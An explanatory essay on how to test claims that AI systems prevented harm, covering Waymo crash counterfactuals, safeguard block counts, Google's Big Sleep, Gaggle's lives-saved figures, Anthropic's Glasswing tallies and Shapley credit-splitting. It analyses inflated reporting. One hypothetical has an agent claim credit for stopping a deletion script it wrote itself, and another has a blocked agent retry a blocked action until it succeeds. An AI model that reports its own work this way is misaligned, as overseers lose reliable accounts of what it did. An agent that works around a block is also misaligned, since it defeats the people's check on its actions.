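# Claims That AI Systems Prevented Harm: How to Test Them and Count Failures by the Same Rules

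## What it means to say an AI system prevented harm

A prevented-harm claim is a statement that some harm would have happened, or would have been worse, without an AI system. Developers of self-driving cars make such claims about crashes. Developers of software agents, programs that carry out computer tasks with little human direction, make them about deleted data and security breaches, and sometimes the agents produce such claims themselves. All of these claims depend on what would have happened without the system, which nobody observed. Many statements about failures have the same problem, because whether a crash counts against the system or the person watching it also depends on what would have happened otherwise.

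In November 2018 Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, attributed a crash to its test driver and claimed that its software would have avoided it. On October 19, a Waymo minivan being tested in Mountain View, California, had collided with a motorcycle and injured the rider. In Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving*, chief executive John Krafcik explained that the driver saw a car on his left move abruptly toward his lane, took control and steered right, without seeing the motorcyclist passing on that side. The driver was trying to avoid one collision, Krafcik wrote, "but his response contributed to another." He wrote that the software "would have avoided the collision by taking a safer course of action"; in Waymo's simulation, it slowed down and nudged over within its own lane. The software had no chance to do this in the actual crash because the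 driver had taken control.

An outsider could check a fair amount of this. California required a collision report, and Waymo's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018) puts the minivan at about 21 mph, in self-driving mode, when the car on its left began changing lanes to get around a box truck. The test driver took over "out of an abundance of caution" and started moving into the right-hand lane, which a motorcycle doing about 28 mph had just entered to overtake. The two vehicles touched at the minivan's right rear corner. A Waymo program manager signed this account under penalty of perjury. The form doesn't mention a simulation, and the box ticked is "Conventional Mode" rather than "Autonomous Mode", which is accurate for the moment of impact.

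The simulation is the part of the claim that outsiders cannot check. TechHQ's *Human crashes robot-driven car* pointed out at the time that Waymo released no empirical data about the incident. Nobody outside the company could tell whether the simulated car and motorcycle reacted to the minivan's new path, how many variations Waymo ran, or how often the simulator had been right before. Krafcik praised the software for correctly predicting what both vehicles would do. Two years earlier, Waymo had attributed 6 of its 124 reportable disengagements (switches out of self-driving mode) to wrong predictions of that sort. Six in 635,868 miles is not many, and the software had changed since, but those errors are a reason to want to see the simulation.

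The claim may still be true. According to the form, the minivan hit the motorcycle while moving into the right-hand lane, so it would very likely have missed it by staying in the middle lane. It is still unclear whether slowing and nudging would have avoided the merging car. Waymo was using replays before this crash. Its *Disengagement Report* (2016) describes an in-house simulator that replays driver takeovers, predicts what the car and everyone nearby would have done, and can generate thousands of variations. In Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), self-driving car consultant Brad Templeton defends the practice. He argues that many takeovers are unnecessary because companies train safety drivers to take over whenever they feel uncomfortable, and that a replay is a sensible way to find out which. Waymo did have a motive to make the claim. According to Government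 Technology's *In Waymo Self-Driving Car Crash, Human Driver Was at Fault* (2018), the crash came days before Waymo became the first company with California's permission to test cars without drivers. That motive is a reason to ask for the evidence, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

A counterfactual is what would have happened had one stated thing been different, in this case had the driver left the wheel alone. The driver was a supervisor, a person whose job is to watch, approve or take over from an AI system. For a software agent, the supervisor might be an engineer who clicks "approve" before a command runs. A rescue is a supervisor's intervention that stops the system from causing harm. Whether there was any harm for the driver in Mountain View to prevent depends on the same counterfactual as the rest of Krafcik's claim. His is a prevented-harm claim in reverse, because the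 harm happened and he argued that it would not have happened had the system stayed in charge.

### Two outcomes, one of them unseen

In the standard statistical notation, which Holland (1986) uses in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, a unit $u$ (a patient, a car trip, an agent's task) has two potential outcomes, $Y_t(u)$ if it gets the treatment and $Y_c(u)$ if it gets the control. The effect of the treatment on that unit is $Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

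The treatment is an AI system in operation, and the control is whatever would have been there instead. $Y$ is 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it does not. Every case then falls into one of four cells, depending on the value of $Y$ under treatment and under control.

| | Harm without the system | No harm without the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm with the system** | Harm either way | Harm caused |
| **No harm with the system** | Harm prevented | Harm neither way |

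*Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) gives the blunter names vaccine researchers use for the four cells. People who would catch the disease with or without the vaccine are "doomed," and those who would catch it in neither case are "immune." Those who would catch it only if vaccinated are "harmed," and those who would catch it only if unvaccinated are "protected."

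An observer can tell which row a case belongs in but not which column, because the column depends on what would have happened without the system. If the system was running and nothing bad happened, the case belongs in the bottom row, and most car trips there would surely have been harmless without the system too. *Uncovering Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Pragmatic Gerontology Trials* (2025) makes the same point about patients, since survivors in the treated group include both people the treatment protected and people who would have lived anyway. Deaths in the treated group are also a mixture, unless the analyst assumes that the treatment never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived. That can be a reasonable assumption about a mild drug, but applied to an AI system, it would rule out in advance that the system caused any accident.

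Holland describes two ways around the problem. The first, which he calls the scientific solution, assumes that things stay the same. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on can reasonably conclude that it would otherwise have stayed off, provided it had not been flickering by itself. Waymo's replay is a solution of this kind, and it works if the simulated road users behave as the real ones would have. The second, the statistical solution, estimates an average effect instead of the effect in a single case. Researchers expose some units to the treatment and others to the control, then take the difference in mean outcomes, $E(Y_t) - E(Y_c)$.

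Averages don't show how many people a treatment saved and how many it harmed, though, and that matters for assigning credit. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80 percent and kills the other 20. Out of 100 patients, 80 survive under either treatment. But the first saves 30 people who would have died and kills nobody, while the second saves 40 and kills 10 who would have lived.

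Even a randomized trial cannot show exactly how many people a treatment saved and how many it killed, because it shows how many patients do badly in each group but not what would have happened to each patient in the other group. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) explain in *Counterfactual Harm* that a trial therefore yields only bounds on the number of people harmed. If 50 of every 100 patients die without treatment and 20 die with it, the treatment may have saved 30 and killed none, saved 50 and killed 20, or anything in between. The net prevented harm, which is the harms expected without the system minus the harms that occurred with it, is 30 deaths in every case. The gross prevented harm is the number saved before subtracting the harms the system caused. Here it could be anywhere from 30 to 50, so a developer who quotes a gross figure can choose any number in that range without contradicting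 the data.

### Compared with what

Holland also insists that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. The comparison case is the alternative used to judge a claim, and changing it can move an event from one cell of the table to another.

Whether an AI system prevented harm depends on what its action is compared with. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) give an example in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. A self-driving car detects a stationary vehicle ahead on a highway, 8 seconds from impact. Handing control to the driver, Bob, could take 10 seconds, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Both drivers would have fared much worse if the car had done nothing, so it lessened the harm by that comparison. But Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved around the obstacle unhurt. If he is right, the car caused harm compared with alerting him.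 Beckers and colleagues treat such disputes as disagreements about the proper default, and they consider it a strength of their definition that it makes the disagreement explicit. The comparison could also be with an attentive human driver, which Waymo chose after one of its cars struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026.

Showing that one option does better than a second, and the second better than a third, does not always show that the first does better than the third. Sawant and Stensrud construct an example with tuberculosis in which at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, yet at least two-thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on nothing. This can happen because counting who ends up worse off ignores how much worse off they are. It cannot happen when the only outcomes are harm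 and no harm, because harm prevented minus harm caused is then the difference between two rates. But crashes and data losses vary in severity, so a developer who shows that its new software does better than the old in most cases, and the old better than human drivers in most cases, still has to compare the new software with human drivers directly.

Backups are a further complication. In a standard example from Collins's *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle while Billy stands ready to throw another if she doesn't. Suzy broke the bottle, but it would have been broken without her. Now suppose an agent declines to run a destructive command that a permission check would have blocked a moment later. In everyday speech, the agent prevented the harm. Under the counterfactual definition, the case counts as no harm either way, at least if the comparison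 case keeps the permission check in place.

### Asymmetric accounting

Asymmetric accounting means using a looser rule to attribute good outcomes to a system than to attribute bad ones. It has three parts, which can occur separately.

Estimates of prevented harm can be too generous. A developer may pick a weak comparison case, assume that every averted event would have been a disaster, or rely on a simulation that nobody else can inspect. One test is whether the same kind of evidence would be accepted as showing that the system failed. If one unpublished replay is enough to credit Waymo's software with avoiding a crash, then one unpublished replay in which the software hits somebody should be enough to count a crash against it, even though the driver took over in time and nobody got hurt. Waymo seems to have come closer to this standard internally than its public statement suggests. Its 2016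 filing describes engineers using the same simulator to find takeovers that mattered for safety and fix the software.

Failures can also be assigned to people. An attribution rule determines whether an outcome is attributed to the system, a person or something else. "Whoever had control at the moment of impact" is a clear rule, and it attributes the Mountain View crash to the driver. Applied evenly, it would also credit drivers with every safe outcome that followed a takeover. Companies can apply similar rules to software agents, as Amazon did when it attributed an outage involving its coding agent Kiro to "user error."

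Reporting can also be selective, with fair entries chosen unfairly. Waymo wrote in 2016 that its cars left self-driving mode many thousands of times a year, the vast majority of them for routine reasons. It reported 124 of these exits under the state's definition, which covers detected failures of the technology and takeovers that were needed for safe operation. It gave each of the 124 one line with the month, the kind of road and a short cause, such as "unwanted maneuver of the vehicle," while its chief executive wrote a post about the Mountain View takeover that included the result of its replay.

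A company can mislead readers without lying. Suppose a fleet has twenty takeovers in a year. Replays suggest that in four of them the software would have crashed, that in one the supervisor turned a harmless situation into an accident, and that the other fifteen made no difference. The company writes publicly about the one and files the four as disengagements, with a short cause for each. Everything it has published is true, but readers will conclude that supervisors are the main danger, when on the company's own evidence they prevented four crashes and caused one. Fact-checking the post wouldn't reveal the problem, because finding it requires the whole set of events and a check that the same rule was applied to all of them. For the same reason, one lopsided statement such as Krafcik's can't establish that a company counts events unevenly. It only gives outsiders a reason to ask for the full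 record.

### Claims by developers and claims by agents

How to check a claim depends on who makes it. A developer's claim comes from identifiable people who hold the logs, can release them, and sometimes sign forms under penalty of perjury. They also have products to sell and time to choose their words and examples.

An agent usually claims to have prevented harm in the summary it writes at the end of a task. Suppose it reports that it noticed a cleanup script was about to erase a customer database and stopped it. The same model produced both the actions and the account of them, and no one has independently confirmed either. Whether the agent prevented harm also depends on what would have happened otherwise, which the report doesn't specify. If the log shows that the agent wrote the script itself ten minutes earlier, its last-minute check prevented harm compared with the same agent without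 that check, but not compared with having no agent, because the database would never have been in danger.

On the other hand, an agent's claim can be easier to test than a claim about a crash. Nobody can recreate the situation with the minivan, the box truck and the motorcycle on El Camino Real, but an engineer can often restore a copy of the database and run the script on it, which is about as close to Holland's light switch as this subject gets. The test shows only what the script does when it runs, not whether anyone would have run it on the real database or whether a backup would have quickly undone the damage.

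## From a blocked action to a harm that would have happened

Running a blocked script on a restored copy of a database tests one event. Developers usually report totals instead, such as the number of commands blocked, alerts sent or security flaws fixed. These totals are easy to produce because they come straight from the safeguard's log, but they are nearly always much larger than the number of harms prevented. A permission check that stops every command containing the word "delete" will stop many commands, most of which would only have removed temporary files.

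A block is a prevented harm only if the threat was real, it would have succeeded and done damage, and nothing else would have stopped it. A log of blocks usually doesn't show whether any of these conditions were met.

### Ten thousand blocks, three hundred harms

Suppose a company runs coding agents for a year and its safeguard blocks 10,000 of their actions. Engineers go through the blocks and judge that 20 percent, or 2,000, were truly dangerous, such as commands aimed at the live database instead of the test copy. Of those, 30 percent would have done damage if run, which leaves 600. (A test run shows both whether a command works and whether it does damage, so one share covers both questions here.) Backups or code review would have stopped half of the 600 anyway. The number of harms the safeguard prevented is

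$$10{,}000 \times 0.20 \times 0.30 \times 0.50 = 300,$$

or 3 percent of the number of blocks.

The estimate of 300 is uncertain because errors in the shares multiply. If each share could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the dangerous share is between 13 and 30 percent, the damaging share between 20 and 45, and the share that nothing else would have stopped between 33 and 75. The safeguard prevented about 90 harms if all three estimates are too high by that factor, and about 1,000 if all three are too low. Independent errors would partly cancel, narrowing the range to roughly 150 to 600, but independence is doubtful when one team estimates all three shares and would like the answer to be large.

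The company's engineers could draw 200 of the 10,000 blocks at random and follow each one through every question, instead of reviewing them all. Suppose they find 40 dangerous actions, 12 of which would have done damage, and 6 of those 12 would have got past everything else. Six out of 200 is again 3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.4 to 6.4 percent, so the estimate for the year is 140 to 640 harms. That interval accounts for sampling error but not for engineers misjudging what a backup would have caught. A company can test those judgments more directly by letting a random share of blocked cases through.

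Each share also has to be measured among the cases left after the earlier questions. If backups can undo half of all dangerous commands, they might still undo far fewer than half of the 600. A deletion that a backup reverses in five minutes was never very damaging, so the 600 probably include a disproportionate number of commands that backups don't cover. If backups and review would have stopped only a tenth of the 600, the safeguard prevented 540 harms, and applying the half would underestimate that at 300.

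Retries can also inflate the count. A blocked agent may try the same action another way, so the log may show five blocks for one attempted deletion. If the sixth try succeeds, the five earlier blocks did not prevent the deletion. If the agents averaged 2.5 blocks per attempted action, the 10,000 blocks came from 4,000 attempted actions, and the same shares give 120 harms.

The figure of 300 also doesn't subtract any harm the safeguard caused. The safeguard interrupted 8,000 harmless actions, and some of those interruptions may have done harm, for instance by delaying a security update.

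### An attack that did not happen

Engineers can at least run a blocked command to see what it does. To assess an attack that never took place, they have to work out what somebody else was planning and whether it would have worked.

Google made a claim of this kind in July 2025. Walker (2025), the company's president of global affairs, wrote in *A summer of security* that Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that searches for unknown security flaws, had found one in the widely used database engine SQLite. According to Walker, only attackers had known about the flaw (CVE-2025-6965), and Google had stopped them before they used it. He believed this was the first time anyone had used an AI agent to "directly foil efforts to exploit a vulnerability in the wild."

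A Google spokesperson explained the sequence of events in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. Google's threat analysts had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, but couldn't tell which flaw it was. They passed the clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find it. Google would not say who the attackers were or what the clues were, and it refused a reporter's request for further technical details, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*.

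The threat may well have been real, but outsiders have to trust Google that Big Sleep found the same flaw the attackers had. SQLite could contain more than one unknown flaw, and the spokesperson described the clues as "limited indicators," so Big Sleep may have found a different one.

It's harder still to say whether the attack would have succeeded. *SQLite* (Coopersmith, 2025), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces two descriptions of the flaw. SQLite's developers wrote that an attacker must already be able to insert arbitrary database commands into an application. Google rated the flaw as high severity and warned in its advisory that attackers could use it to run their own code on the machine. If both are right, the attackers needed some other way in first but could have done serious damage once they had it. Google named no target, so outsiders can't estimate how much damage.

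SecurityWeek also noted at the time that the US government's list of exploited flaws, which is known to be incomplete, contained none from SQLite. That appears to have changed in June 2026. Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Android security advisory* (2026) relays Android's warning that a flaw numbered CVE-2025-48595 "may be under limited, targeted exploitation," and adds that the US agency put it on the list the next day. Divested's *Android Patch Gap Absurdity* (2026) says that this is the Big Sleep flaw under a second number, and that the fix reached Android's public release 339 days after SQLite shipped it. GrapheneOS (2026), which makes a security-focused version of Android, also complained that the fix had been public since July 2025 while phone makers were slow to pass it on.

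Android's warning may mean that attackers used the flaw against phones that never got the fix. That would be new evidence that the threat was real, but it would also mean that Google foiled the attack only for people whose software was up to date. Or the warning may simply repeat Google's 2025 intelligence, as a post catalogued by CIRCL (2026), Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, speculates. In that case, treating it as confirmation would count the same evidence twice.

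Google made a more careful claim in May 2026 about another planned attack. Criminals had written a script to bypass two-factor authentication, the extra login step after a password, in a popular system administration tool, and planned to use it on a large scale. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says that its discovery of the flaw "may have prevented its use." This claim credits Google's analysts rather than an AI agent, but it raises the same questions. The evidence that the threat was real is better than in 2025, because the analysts had the attackers' script and not just traces of a plan. Google still had good reason to hedge, because the script worked only with a valid username and password, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' own mistakes in carrying out the attack had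 probably interfered with it. If those mistakes would have made the attack fail anyway, Google's discovery didn't prevent it, though it may have prevented a second, more competent attempt.

The 2025 claim had weaker public evidence and stronger wording. "May have prevented" would have suited it too.

### Alerts counted as lives

Gaggle sells AI software that scans what students write and store in their school accounts for signs of self-harm and violence. About 1,500 American school districts use it on some 6 million students, according to Fortune (2025). The digital rights group EFF reports that Gaggle claimed in its marketing to schools to have saved 5,790 student lives between 2018 and 2023, using a measure it designed itself.

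An alert saved a student's life only if the student was in danger, and not quoting a song or writing a story. It must also be true that, without the alert, the student would have attempted suicide, the attempt would have been fatal, which most are not, and no friend, parent or teacher would have stepped in. In a letter to US senators, Gaggle (2021) quotes a school superintendent talking about an alert on a seven-year-old: "who knows what might have happened?" Her question describes the problem fairly, but in her next sentence she credits Gaggle with having saved some of her students' lives.

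A rough calculation shows how large the claim is. Suppose Gaggle had watched 6 million students for all six years, and that without it they would have died by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, which is about the American rate for older teenagers and well above the rate for younger children. That would be 600 deaths a year, or 3,600 in total. To reach its figure, Gaggle would have had to prevent all of these deaths and 2,190 more. The company may also be counting people it saved from violence, so the calculation doesn't refute the figure outright, but it suggests that Gaggle was counting serious alerts rather than deaths that would have happened.

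Researchers have found little to support claims like this. EdSurge's *What Do We Know About the Edtech Services That Watch Students?* (2025) says monitoring companies base their claims of thousands of lives saved on internal data about their own alerts. It cites Jessica Paige of the research organization RAND, who wrote in 2024 that there was little evidence that these services effectively identify suicidal students. EFF says no comprehensive or independent study has linked the software to increased student safety. With millions of students monitored, some of Gaggle's alerts have probably reached an adult in time to save a student, but nobody knows how many.

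The monitoring has also done harm, which even a careful count of lives saved leaves out. The Independent reports that when the Seattle Times and the Associated Press requested records from a school district in Vancouver, Washington, officials accidentally gave reporters links to screenshots that Gaggle had stored without a password. In some of them, students described suicide attempts. EFF adds that schools short of counsellors often hand alerts to police officers with no training in youth mental health.

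### Flaws found, fixed and exploited

Anthropic publishes a much more detailed record of its work on software security. Under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, the company gives outside organizations access to its models to find and repair security flaws, and it also uses the models itself to search open-source software for flaws. Anthropic (2026) gives running totals for the open-source search.

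| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 629 |

Journalists and critics often use a lower number of fixes. The security company VulnCheck counts 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, the public list of individual findings (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Maintainers have received reports of another 4,866, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains the difference between 217 and Anthropic's figure of 629. Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, and only 217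 of those have the status "fixed" in the ledger. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft quietly fix in their own products.

The share of flaws judged to be real depends on who is judging. The outside firms confirmed 94.2 percent of what they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers will probably never fix, for instance because the affected code is hard to reach. Most of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without any outside review. Of a batch of 34 reports, the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, while nine were still waiting. VulnCheck takes this as a reason to doubt the 94.2 percent. That isn't quite fair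 if, as seems likely, curl received those reports unreviewed, but it's a good reason not to apply the rate to the other 31,590 candidates.

The models also tend to overrate the severity of flaws. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers assessed. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way.

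Most real flaws never hurt anyone, because attackers never use them. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 percent of the number published in that period. Applied to the 217 fixed flaws, that rate gives

$$217 \times 0.014 \approx 3$$

flaws that attackers would have exploited. With Anthropic's 629 the answer is about nine. Either way it is a tiny fraction of 37,966, but it is only an illustration, and the true number could be several times higher or lower.

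CyberScoop (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, flaws found with AI help were exploited about as often as other flaws. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061, or 1.3 percent. For flaws credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck counted 2 exploited out of 442 by November, or 0.45 percent. At that rate, the 217 fixes would include one exploited flaw rather than three, though attackers have had less time to exploit the recent flaws.

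A deeper problem is that all these rates describe what attackers did with flaws after someone had found and published them, often with a fix available, while a prevented-harm claim is about what attackers would have done if Claude had never found the flaw. That rate could be lower, because some of these flaws had gone unnoticed for a long time and publishing a flaw tells attackers where to look. If the attackers who used the two exploited Anthropic flaws learned of them from the published details, those attacks count against the programme. But the rate could also be higher, because Anthropic gives priority to critical and high-severity flaws in important software, and attackers now have capable models of their own that may find the same flaws Claude can find this year.

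Defenders have such models as well, so someone else might have stopped the harm. Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck notes that, in another case, the security group AISLE found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. If someone else would have fixed a flaw a month later, finding it first prevents only a month of risk.

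A fix may also fail to protect people. Anthropic warns that a released patch may not be widely installed, and the SQLite fix took 339 days to reach Android's public release. Patches can also be faulty, especially when AI writes them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models write patches for six serious flaws. The models rarely blocked every known way to exploit a flaw without breaking something else, and they sometimes wrote code that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place.

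To its credit, Anthropic doesn't present its 37,966 candidates as harms prevented. It calls the number of patches a more reliable sign of impact than the number of confirmed flaws, and in November it lowered three of its totals after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates. Three exploited flaws, if that is the right number, could matter a great deal, because a single flaw in a widely used program can expose thousands of organizations. Even a perfect count of exploited flaws would therefore be a poor measure of the amount of harm.

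### Two safeguards, one harm

Several safeguards often help stop the same harm, and the maker of each can then claim to have prevented it. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model "helped to detect and prevent" a fraudulent $1.5 million wire transfer at a partner bank, after someone had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The word "helped" is fair, but if the bank's staff and the seller of its fraud software also helped, all three could report the same $1.5 million, and a reader who added up their reports would get $4.5 million.

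Suppose a company runs two safeguards from different vendors. Over a year, both detect the same 100 incidents, and either one alone would have stopped them all. Each vendor claims 100 prevented harms, which makes 200 claims for 100 incidents. Each safeguard prevented nothing by the counterfactual test, because removing it alone would have let no harm through. But if the company had run neither, there would have been 100 harms.

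The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, is a standard way to split the credit. Imagine the safeguards arriving one at a time, and record how many harms each one prevents on top of those already there. A safeguard's share is its average over all possible orders of arrival:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

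Here $n$ is the number of safeguards, $\pi$ is an order in which they are added, $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of safeguards added before $i$ in that order, and $v(S)$ is the number of harms that a set of safeguards $S$ prevents. With two safeguards there are only two orders.

| Order of arrival | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 100 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 100 |
| Average | 50 | 50 |

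The shares always sum to the true total, so nobody can count a harm twice. A safeguard that stops more incidents also gets a larger share. Suppose A stops all 100 incidents and B can stop only 60 of them. A adds 100 when it comes first and 40 when it comes second, so its share is the average, 70. B adds 60 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its share is 30.

A buyer can't use a safeguard's fair share of the credit to decide whether to buy or cancel it. In the original case, buying either safeguard would prevent 100 harms at a company with neither, but adding the other would prevent no more. No purchase or cancellation changes the number of harms by 50. In practice, the second safeguard usually prevents some harms because the first is sometimes down or misses a case. How many it prevents depends on how often the two fail together, which the 50/50 split doesn't measure.

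The same split can also describe the opposite situation. Suppose, in the SQLite case, that Google's analysts could not have identified the flaw without Big Sleep, and that Big Sleep would not have found it without their clues. Whichever is added second then gets all the credit, so the Shapley value is again half each. But removing either one would leave the flaw unfound, whereas removing A or B alone loses nothing.

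Shares of credit also depend on how people divide the safeguards. If vendor A splits its product into two modules, each able to stop all 100 incidents alone, each of the three safeguards now gets a third of the credit. A's share rises from 50 to about 67, though the company is no safer. Human reviewers and backups that could have stopped an incident also belong in the calculation, and a vendor can increase its share by leaving them out.

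The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar objection to sharing out credit in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A hundred miners are trapped, and four people on a platform can provide just enough weight to raise them to safety. You could be one of the four, or go elsewhere and save ten people by yourself. If you go, a fifth person will take your place on the platform. Sharing the credit equally implies that you should join the four, because you would get credit for 25 lives instead of ten, even though 110 people survive if you leave and only 100 if you join. Parfit concluded that you should ask what difference your act makes, not what share of the total you would get.

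Parfit also argued that we have to consider what people do together as well as what each does alone. In another of his examples, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither person's act makes a difference to whether he dies, but together they kill him. Similarly, a company that looks at its two safeguards only one at a time will find that it can do without A and that it can do without B, but if it cancels both contracts, it will have 100 incidents the next year.

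The useful figures for a buyer are the number of harms that all the safeguards prevent together and the number that removing each one alone would allow. In the example, the two safeguards together prevent 100 harms, and removing either one alone would allow none. A vendor can't work out these figures from its own log, because they depend on what else the customer has installed.

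## Judging a claim about a single incident

In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo claimed that a human driver would have hit her harder.

Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that the girl "suddenly entered the roadway from behind a tall SUV" and that the car braked hard, slowing from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to Waymo's "peer-reviewed model," a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo called the difference "a demonstration of the material safety benefit of the Waymo Driver," its name for the system that drives the car.

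A car moving at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of the same car at 6 mph, so the benefit was substantial if the comparison is right. But peer reviewers had assessed Waymo's method, not the 14 mph figure, which depends on the model's assumptions.

### What investigators have established

The fullest public account is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a set of preliminary facts released on March 3. At about 8:30 on a Friday morning, the Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was empty. It turned left onto 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph. Five cars were lined up at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one by its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo, and crossed quickly between that car and the Chevrolet Suburban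 ahead of it. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries.

The speed limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, but a school zone with a 15-mph limit had ended only about 40 feet earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car had probably been speeding moments before. It may have been, but a speed of 17 mph doesn't show that. If the car braked over the last few metres, it had about 9 metres after the school zone to go from 15 to 17 mph. That would take an acceleration of 0.7 m/s², which is gentle for a car that has just pulled away from a stop sign. A record of the car's speed since the turn would show whether it had been speeding.

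The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls, opened its own investigation five days after the crash. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the young pedestrians, which includes how the car approached the girl as well as how it reacted to her.

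Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion since. NHTSA opened another inquiry in November 2026, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, but it concerns school buses, not this crash (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

### The attentive driver in Waymo's model

Waymo calls its model NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. A conflict is a situation where someone must brake or swerve urgently to avoid a crash. The model predicts when such a driver would react and what the driver would do next.

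Researchers once handled the first part with a fixed response time, such as 1.25 seconds for the brake lights of a car ahead. Engström, Liu and colleagues, in *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*, object that people react faster when danger develops quickly, and that on a real road it's often unclear when to start the clock. They start it at the first surprising evidence of a conflict, such as a car ahead braking for no visible reason. They then measure the ramp-up time, which is how long the evidence takes to become unmistakable. For drivers closing in on a car ahead, they found

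$$\text{response time} = 0.63 + 0.47 \times \text{ramp-up time},$$

with both times in seconds. If the danger is obvious at once, the predicted response takes 0.63 seconds. If it takes a second to become obvious, the response takes 1.1 seconds.

The equation comes from 36 crashes and near-crashes in a study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers during everyday driving. Engström and colleagues left out drivers who were drowsy or looking away. The correlation between ramp-up time and response time was 0.55, so response times still varied a good deal between drivers.

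To validate the equation, they compared its predictions with average response times from four driving-simulator experiments. It predicted 0.94 seconds where people had averaged 1.04, and 2.36 seconds where they had averaged 3.16. It explained 62 percent of the variation among the four averages. That is encouraging, but four averages aren't many, and in every experiment the danger was a vehicle braking ahead, which is a different kind of surprise from a child running out from behind an SUV.

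Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that Waymo has since fitted similar models for many other kinds of conflict. Their paper gives no response-time equation for pedestrians, so outsiders can't recalculate the figure of 14 mph. It does specify that once the modelled driver reacts, deceleration builds up over about 0.28 seconds to a maximum of 8.3 m/s² (0.85 g), which the researchers took from human crashes and near-crashes. The modelled driver can also swerve. The model uses a single response time for each situation, although real attentive drivers would differ.

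Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, tested the model on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In 16 simulated conflicts started by another road user, Waymo's software avoided 12 collisions and NIEON avoided 10. The difference came entirely from intersections, mainly because Waymo's software reacted earlier. Both avoided every collision in the seven conflicts that involved pedestrians, cyclists or oncoming cars. The study is decent evidence that Waymo's software reacts faster than an attentive human at intersections, but it provides little evidence of how the two compare when a child runs into the road.

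NIEON also starts with Waymo's speed and position at the moment the conflict begins, so its result reflects whatever the software did before then. In one of the Chandler cases, Waymo's software, and therefore NIEON, approached at the speed limit, while the real driver had been travelling just below it. As a result, NIEON had a slightly higher risk of serious injury than the driver in the actual fatal crash, even though it models an attentive human.

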